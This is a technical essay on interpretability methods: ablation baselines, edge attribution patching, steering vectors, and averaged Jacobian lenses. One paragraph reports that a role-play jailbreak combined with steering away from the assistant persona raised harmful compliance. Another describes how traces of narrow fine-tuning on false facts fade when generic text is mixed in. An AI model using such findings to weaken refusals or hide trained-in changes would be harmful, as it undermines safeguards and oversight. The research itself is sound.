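The loss from resampling is roughly twice the loss from mean ablation, close to what the toy model predicts. The ordinary mean and the counterfactual mean give nearly the same loss, so changing the names before averaging made little difference for a typical component. It could still matter a lot for the few heads that detect a repeated name, because a median would not show an effect confined to so few heads.

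Li and Janson then tested whole circuits by ablating everything outside them. On the indirect-object task, with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest loss on a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

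These margins are less impressive than they look, partly because optimal ablation minimises the same loss used to score it in the comparison, and for total ablations it provably wins. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) also point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that replacing a component with a constant amounts to adding a bias term to the residual stream. Optimising many constants at once is then a little like fine-tuning the model's biases for the task, which may account for some of the recovered performance.

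The rank correlation of 0.907 is better evidence, if one accepts counterfactual ablation as the standard. A comparison with circuits that earlier researchers found by hand is also better evidence. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuits of the same size had losses only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on the indirect-object task and 42% lower on the year task. Under the other ablations, automatically found circuits had losses 70% to 85% lower, even though they were smaller than the hand-found ones. If the hand-found circuits contain the important parts, the other ablations gave them losses that were too high.

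Optimal ablation still depends on the reference distribution. If a component's output is the same on every reference prompt, that output is the optimal constant, and the measured importance is zero. In corpus B, the optimal constant for the switch is 0.90 under squared error. Under absolute error it is 1, the median, so the ablation would not change the output on the test prompt.

### Corrupted prompts and EAP-IG

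A large model has a great many connections, and ablating each one needs a separate run. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the score for a component c as

EAP(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a_c

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is a corrupted version with a different answer, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer to x. The score multiplies the change in the component's output by the slope of L. It fails when the slope is near zero at the original prompt but a larger change in the component's output would greatly affect L.

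EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, replaces that single slope with an average over m points:

EAP-IG(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a_c, for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

Li and Subramani compute integrated gradients using five points on the straight line from z′, the embeddings of the corrupted prompt, to z, the embeddings of the original. The corrupted prompt therefore supplies both the replacement activation and the baseline for integrated gradients.

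The toy model shows why the corruption should change as little as possible. Let L be the output y. If the corrupted prompt keeps x = 5 and turns the switch off, EAP and EAP-IG both give s a score of −5, the exact effect of ablating it. If the corrupted prompt also sets x to 0, the slope with respect to s, which is x, takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the five points, so EAP-IG gives −2. Replacing s alone would still lower the output by 5, but integrated gradients again splits the credit between x and s.

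On real tasks, the choice of corruption largely determines what the scores measure. For multiple-choice science questions, Li and Subramani reorder the options so that the correct answer gets a different letter. A component that recalls the relevant fact could score low because it behaves much the same on both versions, while one that tracks the position of the correct option would score high. The resulting circuit may therefore reflect how the model chooses a letter more than how it recalls scientific facts.

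### Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared the replacement values across several tasks and models. They scored connections with EAP, using a mean, a counterfactual or an optimal constant as the replacement, and built circuits of many sizes from the top-scoring connections. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

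Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer to the original prompt and the correct answer to its counterfactual, and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark's score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuit sizes. Lower scores are better, and random circuits score around 0.7.

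| Task and model | EAP, mean | EAP, optimal | EAP, counterfactual | EAP-IG, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | not run | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 | not run | 0.11 | 0.11 |
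| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.20 | not run | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Counterfactual replacements outperformed mean replacements in all 11 combinations of task and model, including those not in the table. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used counterfactual replacements to evaluate the circuits. A circuit found by comparing paired prompts should do well on a test based on the same comparison.

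One of their tests avoids this circularity. They trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit, then checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the others (1 is perfect). EAP scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactuals. The order is reversed, but the gaps are small and this is only one model, so I would not conclude that means are better. Still, the benchmark's main results are only weak evidence that counterfactuals find more accurate circuits in general.

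Mueller and colleagues also did not fully test optimal ablation, because they trained the constants beforehand to save computing time instead of training them together with the circuit as Li and Janson do.

### When the replacement changes the conclusion

The effect of the replacement values seems to depend on how much of the model they replace and whether they are also used to choose the circuit.

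Li and Subramani's results barely changed when they replaced ablated components' values with means over the corrupted prompts instead of zeros. They tested circuits found in five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and multilayer perceptron blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Ablating an EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by 56% of the model's original accuracy with zeros and 59% with means, beyond the reduction from ablating a random set of the same size.

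The differences were larger for circuits made of individual neurons. Under zero ablation, knocking out a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit. Under mean ablation, the gap was 36.1 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. The results still support the conclusion that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but the size of the effect is less certain. The rerun kept the circuits fixed and changed only the knockout, so it could not test whether a different replacement would have changed which components were selected.

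Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, looked for the attention heads that Llama models use to classify the sentiment of natural text. Matching counterfactuals are hard to write for such text, so they did not use paired prompts. Instead, they averaged over 75 Indonesian examples, split equally between positive, negative and neutral so that the mean would not favour one label. They tested the resulting circuit by keeping only its heads active and, separately, by ablating only those heads. For comparison, they ran the same tests on heads with relevance scores close to zero. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over Indonesian and four related languages.

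| Test | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept with only the circuit active | 90.9% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy kept with only near-zero-score heads active | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy lost when the circuit is knocked out | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy lost when near-zero-score heads are knocked out | 5.8% | 5.6% |

Under zero ablation, keeping only the supposedly irrelevant heads preserves more accuracy than keeping only the circuit, but knocking out the circuit still causes the larger loss. This makes sense because the circuit has about 53 of the model's 672 heads, so a keep-only test replaces around 620 heads and depends heavily on the replacement values, whereas a knockout replaces only about 53. Nur'aini and colleagues treat the knockout as more informative in this check. They also used mean ablation to prune the circuit, which probably inflates its results under mean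 ablation.

The replacement mean is computed from Indonesian text even when the test sentence is in Acehnese or Buginese, so it may also pass later layers a signal that the text is Indonesian. A lower score in those languages could partly reflect this incorrect signal.

The effect is more serious when the replacement determines which components are kept in the circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components from GPT-2 small one by one, discarding any whose ablation had little effect on the task. When the task was to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, accuracy collapsed under zero ablation once they had removed more than about 20% of the model. With mean ablation they could remove 33%, leaving just two attention heads and all the multilayer perceptron blocks, and the model still got every validation example right.

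That is excellent for making a small model. For understanding the original one, it is less helpful, since the smaller models kept on average only 20% of the heads in the known acronym circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that a head can matter under other ablations and still be replaceable by its mean. A head that gives nearly the same output on every acronym prompt would be an example, just like the switch that is always on. (Some of the missing heads may simply have contributed very little.)

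Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found a similar dependence in a small network they had trained to edit strings, for example by copying a string or swapping its first and last symbols. The circuits they found by replacing ablated components with zeros were similar in size to those they found using means, but contained notably different neurons, especially for operations on a single string.

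They computed the means separately for each operation, so when they tested the copying circuit on swap problems, every neuron outside the circuit was set to its average over copying examples. The circuit went on copying, with a faithfulness of only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers. They interpret this as a sign that the circuit keeps performing its original function, but the averages may themselves encode the instruction to copy. Using means over all the operations would help to separate the two explanations.

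### Does a mean keep the model on-distribution?

García-Carrasco and colleagues explain the advantage of mean ablation by saying that a mean is more likely than a zero to keep later components within their normal range of inputs. The usual objection is that a mean may not resemble any real activation, as with the switch's mean of 0.90.

The mean is a good replacement for a component with a large constant output, but little better than zero for one that mostly switches between very different states. Suppose a head writes one of 100 names, each equally often, and represents each name by a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. The mean of these vectors has length 0.1 and lies 0.995 from every real output. Zero lies 1 away, so mean and zero ablation are almost the same. Now suppose the head also adds a fixed vector of length 10 to every output, at right angles to the names. Zero is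 then about 10 away from any real output, while the mean is still 0.995 away, so the mean's advantage comes entirely from the fixed vector.

In experiments, mean ablation usually does less damage than zero ablation. This is consistent with the mean being a more realistic activation, but doesn't prove it. The mean may also do less damage because it preserves information that the task needs, as with the repeated names.

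Mueller and colleagues cite the argument for using a real prompt instead, because a counterfactual sets a component only to values that it would actually produce. This advantage applies only to each component separately. If a head's output comes from a sentence about Alice while the rest of the model is processing one about Mary, every activation may be real, but the model may never produce that combination. Li and Janson count such contradictions as spoofing, and resampling from unrelated prompts is especially prone to them.

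A closely matched pair has fewer contradictions because the two prompts convey mostly the same information. Such a pair is easy to write for a templated sentence about Mary and John, but often not for natural text. When it isn't, the best substitute is probably a mean over prompts of the same kind that deliberately vary the property of interest.

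## Choosing the contrasting prompts for a steering vector

Steering adds a vector to a component's output, whereas mean ablation replaces the output with an average. The vector is usually the difference between two averages, so the researcher has to choose two sets of prompts. The vector reflects every difference between those sets, whether intended or not.

Let P be a set of positive prompts, which show the behaviour or concept of interest, and N a set of negative prompts, which don't. Let h(r) be the residual stream on prompt r at a chosen layer and token position. The difference-of-means vector is

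v = (mean of h(r) over P) − (mean of h(r) over N)

Making and using one takes four steps:

1. Choose the positive and negative prompts.
2. Choose a layer and the token positions at which to record activations.
3. Run the model on every prompt, average each set and subtract.
4. While the model generates new text, replace h with h + αv at that layer, where the coefficient α sets the strength.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, from Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that people often use "difference of means" loosely for several such methods, including one that doesn't average.

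The choice of token positions can also implicitly set how much each example counts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token of every response, so a 400-token answer counts four times as much as a 100-token one. Contrastive Activation Addition records one position per prompt, so every prompt counts equally.

### Whatever differs goes in

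Suppose the activations in the toy network y = s·x are the pair (x, s), and a researcher wants a steering vector for the feature x. The positive prompts average (3, 0.9) and the negative prompts average (1, 0.1), because the switch s tends to be on in text where the feature is strong. Subtracting the averages gives (2, 0.8). If the two sets had the same average s, the vector would have been (2, 0).

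| Prompt | y without steering | y after adding (2, 0.8) | y after adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5, switch off | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| x = 5, switch on | 5 | 12.6 | 7 |

With the switch off, the unmatched vector raises y from 0 to 7 × 0.8 = 5.6, and the matched vector leaves it at 0. The unmatched vector may be better for controlling the output, but it is not the direction for x, because it also moves the switch. On that prompt, moving the switch alone would raise y to 4, and moving the feature alone would leave it at 0. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a vector contains only what its label describes.

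An imbalance in s can also arise by chance. If the switch is on in half of all prompts of each kind, and each set has 50 prompts, the two means of s will typically differ by about 0.1 because of sampling error. The gap of 0.8 in the example is target dependence, because it comes from the kinds of text the researcher chose to compare.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for an image generator, built from prompts about young women and old men. Steering with it changed the gender of the person in the picture along with their age.

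### Matched pairs and unmatched sets

Minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the target concept, are the cleanest way to keep unrelated differences out of a steering vector. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts each of 100 subjects per concept into a template twice, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Both prompts have the same subject and grammar, so these cancel when one prompt's activations are subtracted from the other's. But every positive sentence about emotion ends in "happy", so the vector could represent the word as much as the emotion. Using several words for each emotion would help separate the two.

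To build a steering vector for a behaviour, researchers usually keep the question the same and change the response or the instruction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Each pair puts the same prompt in a shared template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed. When a dataset has several answers to the same question, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) computes the contrast within each question before averaging, which reduces the influence of what the questions are about.

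The benefit of pairing prompts comes from which prompts are in the two sets, not from subtracting pair by pair. With equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means, so pairing the same prompts differently doesn't change the vector.

A natural pair is harder to find for a single word. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) call constructing the contrast a central problem in steering, because positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing. Their prompts ask the model to guess a word from clues. To steer it from "treasury" to "bank", they put "money" and "finance" in both lists of clues, "teller" and "account" only in the positive list, and "bonds" and "reserve" only in the negative one.

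GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and filters cut these to about 130. The filters removed lists that revealed the answer, pairs whose lengths differed by more than two tokens, near-duplicates, and pairs that the model's activations did not separate well. The last filter probably strengthens the vectors, but it also narrows the reference distribution to clues the model already distinguishes.

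On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge scored from 0 to 2 how far the vectors moved sentence completions towards the target word. The average was 0.66 for sentences that would otherwise have led to the source word and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. A simpler vector, made by subtracting the two words' input embeddings, damaged unrelated text far more. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of matching, because the embedding vector also comes from a different layer and doesn't depend on context.

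Unmatched sets take less work to build. For the steering benchmark *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built 144 examples for each of 500 concepts per task, half positive and half negative. GPT-4o-mini wrote positive responses that included the concept. The negative responses were the Gemma models' answers to separately drawn instructions, and were the same for every concept.

The positive and negative sets differ in the concept, in who wrote the text, and often in genre. For a mathematical concept, the positives come from mathematical instructions, but only 15% of the negatives are mathematical. The vector will therefore partly represent mathematics in general, as well as the concept itself.

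Difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting concepts, even though the test included deliberately confusable examples. For steering, prompting the model worked better than every vector. Better-matched negatives might have narrowed that gap, but the benchmark compares methods on the same data, so it cannot show by how much.

Hiramatsu and colleagues try to match the positive and negative sets after choosing them. They contrast PubMedQA, a medical question-answering dataset, with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, chosen so that ordinary assistant behaviour cancels out. Then they pair each positive activation with the most similar negative activation in its batch. Unlike shuffling, this changes the average, because the same negative can be paired with many positives, so negatives that resemble the positives count more. The pairing should remove some accidental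 differences in wording, but it may also remove part of the intended contrast if the nearest negatives are slightly medical.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into a few simpler directions, on these differences. An "unsafe" vector, built from unsafe and safe conversations, contained directions for refusing requests, as would be expected if the unsafe set also contains more requests that the model would normally refuse. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in targeted ways.

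### Subtracting a general mean

Sometimes a researcher wants vectors for hundreds of concepts that, like "elephant", have no natural opposite. The usual solution is to subtract an average over many other concepts.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model with "Tell me about {word}", records the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the mean activation for other random words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues do the same with a baseline of 100 other concepts. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as the chat format and the request for information, and leaves the difference between the chosen concept, such as elephants, and a typical concept on the list.

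A steering vector for "elephant" made by contrasting it with 100 assorted nouns keeps whatever represents being an animal. If the 100 nouns were all animals, most of that would cancel, leaving what distinguishes elephants from horses and frogs. Both are reasonable vectors for "elephant", but they could easily give different results in an experiment that tests whether a model detects an injected animal concept.

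*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a full recipe of this kind for Gemma3-27B. It subtracts the mean over 100 common nouns unrelated to the test words, and for most experiments adds the vector at layer 37 with a coefficient of 4. Across 500 concepts, the average cosine similarity between two vectors was only 0.032. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.)

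Subtracting a mean close to the centre of the whole collection pushes the average similarity towards zero whatever the concepts are, so an average near zero is not evidence that the concepts are nearly independent. The standard deviation of 0.281 is more informative, since it shows that many pairs overlap considerably or point in partly opposite directions.

### Seven prompt formats

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested how much prompt format matters, using Llama-2-7B chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude. One dataset measures a preference for immediate rewards with questions like whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 after a week.

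The researchers created a contrast from such a question in three ways. They appended the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour or the one that doesn't, put an instruction in front that encourages or discourages the behaviour, or put five worked examples in front. Using these methods alone and in every combination gives seven formats. For each format and dataset, they computed a vector from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 others, always with the same plain test format.

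To score a vector, they measured how much it raised the logit of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer. Every format raised this relative logit on average across the datasets, and none was clearly best. But steering lowered it in 29% to 43% of samples, depending on the format, and in 3% to 50% across individual datasets. These shares count every fall, including those too small to change the model's answer. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to how steering will affect any one prompt.

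The vectors differed far more than their performance did, with cosine similarities between formats ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Token position explains part of this, because the activation comes from after the choice when an answer is appended and from just before it otherwise. But even the formats without an appended answer had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Redrawing a few hundred samples in the same format gave a similarity above 0.99, so these differences are almost entirely target dependence.

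These results suggest that prompt format matters less for control than for interpretation. A researcher who wants to shift multiple-choice answers can probably use any of the seven formats. Someone who wants to identify which direction in the model represents impatience has seven candidates, and the steering scores give little reason to prefer one. The study covers one fairly old model and single-token answers, so even the finding about control may not extend to long conversations.

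### When the individual differences agree

How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the prompt format. Each training pair gives a difference, dᵢ = h(rᵢ⁺) − h(rᵢ⁻), and the steering vector is the mean of these differences. Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each dᵢ and that mean. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved in the wrong direction, so this measurement helped predict which behaviours would steer well.

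Suppose all the differences have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of c with one another. In a large set, their mean then has a length of about √c, and their average similarity with that mean is also about √c. An average similarity of 0.5 with the mean therefore corresponds to an average of only about 0.25 between individual pairs, so the differences agree less than the 0.5 may suggest.

Small sets also inflate the score, because each difference is compared with a mean that includes it. Ten differences of equal length at right angles to each other have no direction in common, yet each would have a similarity of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with their mean. With 250 such differences, the similarity would be only 0.06.

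Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), develops this into a fuller set of geometric predictors. It also looks at how well the two sets separate along the steering vector, using the discriminability index

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean positions of the positive and negative activations along the vector, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Behaviours with a higher d′ steered more reliably. This also held along two other directions, found by methods that try to maximize the separation between the two sets.

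The thesis points out that agreement depends on how one pairs the prompts, although the vector does not. If one pairs an impatient answer about money with a patient answer about holidays, the differences will scatter because the topics no longer cancel. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only between datasets with similar pairing. The index d′ doesn't depend on the pairing, because it uses each set as a whole.

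Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where the model doesn't represent a behaviour along anything like a single direction. Prompts that fail to bring out the behaviour consistently could produce the same symptoms. The same datasets tended to do badly in all seven formats, which somewhat supports Braun's explanation. But every format used the same underlying questions, so a dataset of badly chosen questions would also have done badly in all of them. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust a vector, and the natural way to find the cause is to write new questions.

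### Prompts in another language

Most researchers write their contrasting prompts in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) translated 30 roles and 50 questions and built the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. This axis is the mean activation when the model answers in its usual assistant persona, minus the mean when it plays another character.

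Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If noise were the only difference between the languages, the similarity between the Swahili and English axes would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93, so sampling error explains very little of the gap between them.

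The actual cause is less clear. Similarity rose with a language's share of web pages, so the model may represent its assistant role differently in languages it saw less of in training. The prompts may also differ between languages, because a language model translated them and no human checked the translations. In languages with little web text, only 38% of role-playing responses were fully in character, compared with 82% in languages with the most. The researchers kept only the fully in-character responses, and the pattern held when they used all responses, but a poorer translation could still have produced a subtly different role.

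The language of the axis made little difference to steering. The researchers combined harmful requests with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character, in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of requests. Steering away from the assistant persona raised that rate, which averaged only 2.1 percentage points higher with each language's own axis than with the English one.

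Thresholds transferred less well from English than directions did. A related method, activation capping, pushes activations back up whenever their position along the axis falls below a threshold. When the thresholds were calibrated on English, the model's default state already fell below them in all 30 other languages. An English threshold would therefore interfere with a model that is behaving normally in Swahili, even though an English direction may be good enough for steering it.

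### Different vectors, same behaviour

Why can vectors that point in such different directions have such similar effects? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot determine a unique steering vector. Their argument has three stated premises:

- The layers after the steered one are smooth enough for a Jacobian J to approximate the effect of a small change.
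- The prompts vary enough to produce distinguishable activations for different levels of the trait.
- Steering can affect the output at all, so J is not zero.

Adding αv to the activation then changes the logits by roughly αJv. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, steering with v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Such vectors make up the null space of J.

In the toy network, two steering vectors can have the same first-order effect on one prompt and different effects on another. At x = 5 and s = 1, the slopes of y are 1 for x and 5 for s. The vector (5, −1) has no first-order effect there, since 1·5 + 5·(−1) = 0, so steering with (2, 0) or (7, −1) raises y by 2 to first order. On a second prompt, with x = 2 and s = 1, the slopes are 1 and 2, so to first order (2, 0) still raises y by 2, but (7, −1) raises it by 5.

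The proof needs a direction that has no effect on the model's output for any prompt, and the three premises don't guarantee that one exists. The Jacobian J has a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand columns, so its null space may be trivial even for a single prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead cite evidence that such Jacobians have many directions with very small effects. This supports the weaker conclusion that many vectors have almost the same effect for modest values of α.

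Their experiments used five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to v changed classifiers' ratings of the text by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But in a separate check on prompts like those used for extraction, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attributed to noisy classifiers.

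The logit results give less support. Adding a vector as long as v moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further still. But v and its replacement are about √2 times that length apart, so even if the model responded equally to every direction, adding the vector would move the logits only about 0.71 times as far as replacing v. For Qwen, this ratio was 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which may reflect how strongly it responds to v.

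Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence for the weaker conclusion. They split their concept vectors into a small part, built from 16 of the Jacobian lens's token directions, and a remainder with about 93% of the variance. They then used each part, at the same strength, to try to change which item a model reported thinking of. The small part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. Two concept vectors could therefore differ in most of their content and still produce much the same reports.

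The prompts, layer and positions still determine a single difference of means. But the model's behaviour under steering can't show whether that vector is the direction the model uses for honesty or formality, because other vectors would have passed the same test. For the same reason, a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't mean they will steer differently, as the Swahili axis illustrates.

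### The same text in two models

One can also keep the prompts fixed and change the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same text and averaged the difference:

δ̄ⱼ = mean of [h_fine-tuned(r, j) − h_original(r, j)] over texts r

Here j is the token position. They used the middle layer and only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. This text is unrelated to the fine-tuning and is nearly the same kind of generic corpus that people use for average Jacobians. Since both models read the same text, anything they represent in the same way cancels.

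In a study of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice, the averages (δ̄) revealed what the models had been trained on. Translating δ̄ into tokens gave words like "culinary" for a cake model. Adding δ̄ to the activations made the model write about its training topic when asked for a joke about a physicist.

They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model's training had been for. The agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

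Minder and colleagues think the fine-tuned models had overfitted. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the first word of an unrelated web page. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse. Predictions on ordinary text got better in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfitted, but slightly worse in Gemma, where replacing almost any component made predictions somewhat worse.

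Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples from C4, a large web corpus. Even the smallest addition reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer identified the topic on average. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

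Mixing other text into the training data pushes the model to confine the change to relevant prompts. Averaging over generic text then almost entirely removes it, as with the switch that is rarely on in corpus A. If the trace disappears but the model still treats the false facts as true, the change has probably become conditional, and averaging the same difference over recipes would be a better way to look for it.

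## What an average Jacobian keeps and what it cancels

The Jacobian lens averages slopes across prompts, whereas a steering vector is made by averaging activations. The slopes vary in size and sign from prompt to prompt, so their average can differ greatly from the individual slopes.

### From an activation to a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and let h(final, t′) be the stream at the end of the model at position t′. Each layer gets one matrix:

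J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

The average runs over prompts, over source positions t, and over target positions t′ from t onwards, since a token cannot affect earlier positions. To read an activation h from that layer, the researcher computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

Here J·h estimates what the activation will become by the final layer, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1, and sorting these gives a ranked list of tokens. If J is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding directly to middle-layer activations.

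J describes the effect of small changes to the activation at layer ℓ, but the lens multiplies J by the whole activation. It therefore treats everything after layer ℓ as a single linear step.

Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact form:

v(w) = Jᵀ · Γᵀ · u(w)

where u(w) is the row of W_U for token w and Γ holds the fixed gains of the final rescaling step. The token's logit is the inner product of v(w) and h, divided by a positive number that is the same for every token. Ranking tokens by the lens is therefore the same as ranking these inner products.

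Researchers use the directions to change activations as well as to read them. Adding αv(w) to h steers the model towards a token, and removing the part of h that lies along v(w) ablates it. To swap token p for token q, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h and h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and c_swapped is c with its two entries exchanged. The rest of the activation stays the same. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it chose soccer. After they swapped the soccer and rugby coordinates, it answered "Rugby".

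*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a small step along v(w) raises the token's score more, on average over the reference distribution, than an equally small step in any other direction. This is because the slope of the average score is the average of the slopes on individual prompts. On a single prompt, another direction may work better, and v(w) may even lower the score.

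### Fitting the matrix

The fitting algorithm never handles pairs of positions one at a time:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Take one coordinate of the final residual stream and add up its values over all positions.
3. Backpropagate from that sum to get its gradient with respect to the stream at every layer and position.
4. At each layer, average the gradients over source positions. This gives one row of the prompt's matrix.
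5. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over prompts.

A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, but each pass covers all the layers. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings.

The sum in step 2 gives more weight to the openings of texts, where the model has little context. In a 128-token prompt, the first position has 128 targets and the last has only one, so the first half of the prompt supplies 75% of the source-target pairs. One could also read the formula as averaging over each source position's targets before averaging over sources, which would weight every source equally. How much the extra weight on early positions changes J depends on how strongly early tokens affect distant ones.

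These details are easy to get wrong. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four faulty implementations, all of which produced plausible numbers. One recorded the stream before a layer instead of after it and still gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens. That implementation leaves out the first four source positions, as well as the last one, whose sum has a single term that is nearly the identity.

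The Jacobian contains an identity term because each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever is already there passes through to the end. This term is the same in every context, so averaging leaves it unchanged. In Olmo 3 7B, it is so large that directions from a trained model and a randomly initialised one had a cosine similarity of 0.509. Subtracting the identity term reduced the similarity to 0.008. Two lenses can therefore look fairly similar even if neither has captured anything the model learned.

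### Why average at all

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts to filter out how the model uses a concept in any particular one. Suppose a model is asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, works out that the planet is Mars, and answers "red". On this prompt, strengthening the representation of Mars could raise the logit of "red" as much as that of "Mars". On other prompts, the model might use the same representation to name the planet's moons or a Roman god. The effects on "red", "Phobos" and "god" vary with the prompt, but the effect on "Mars" recurs whenever the model might mention the planet, so it should stand out in the average.

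Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts better than the logit lens on all six sets, though only slightly better on two. It also did better than the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a question whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

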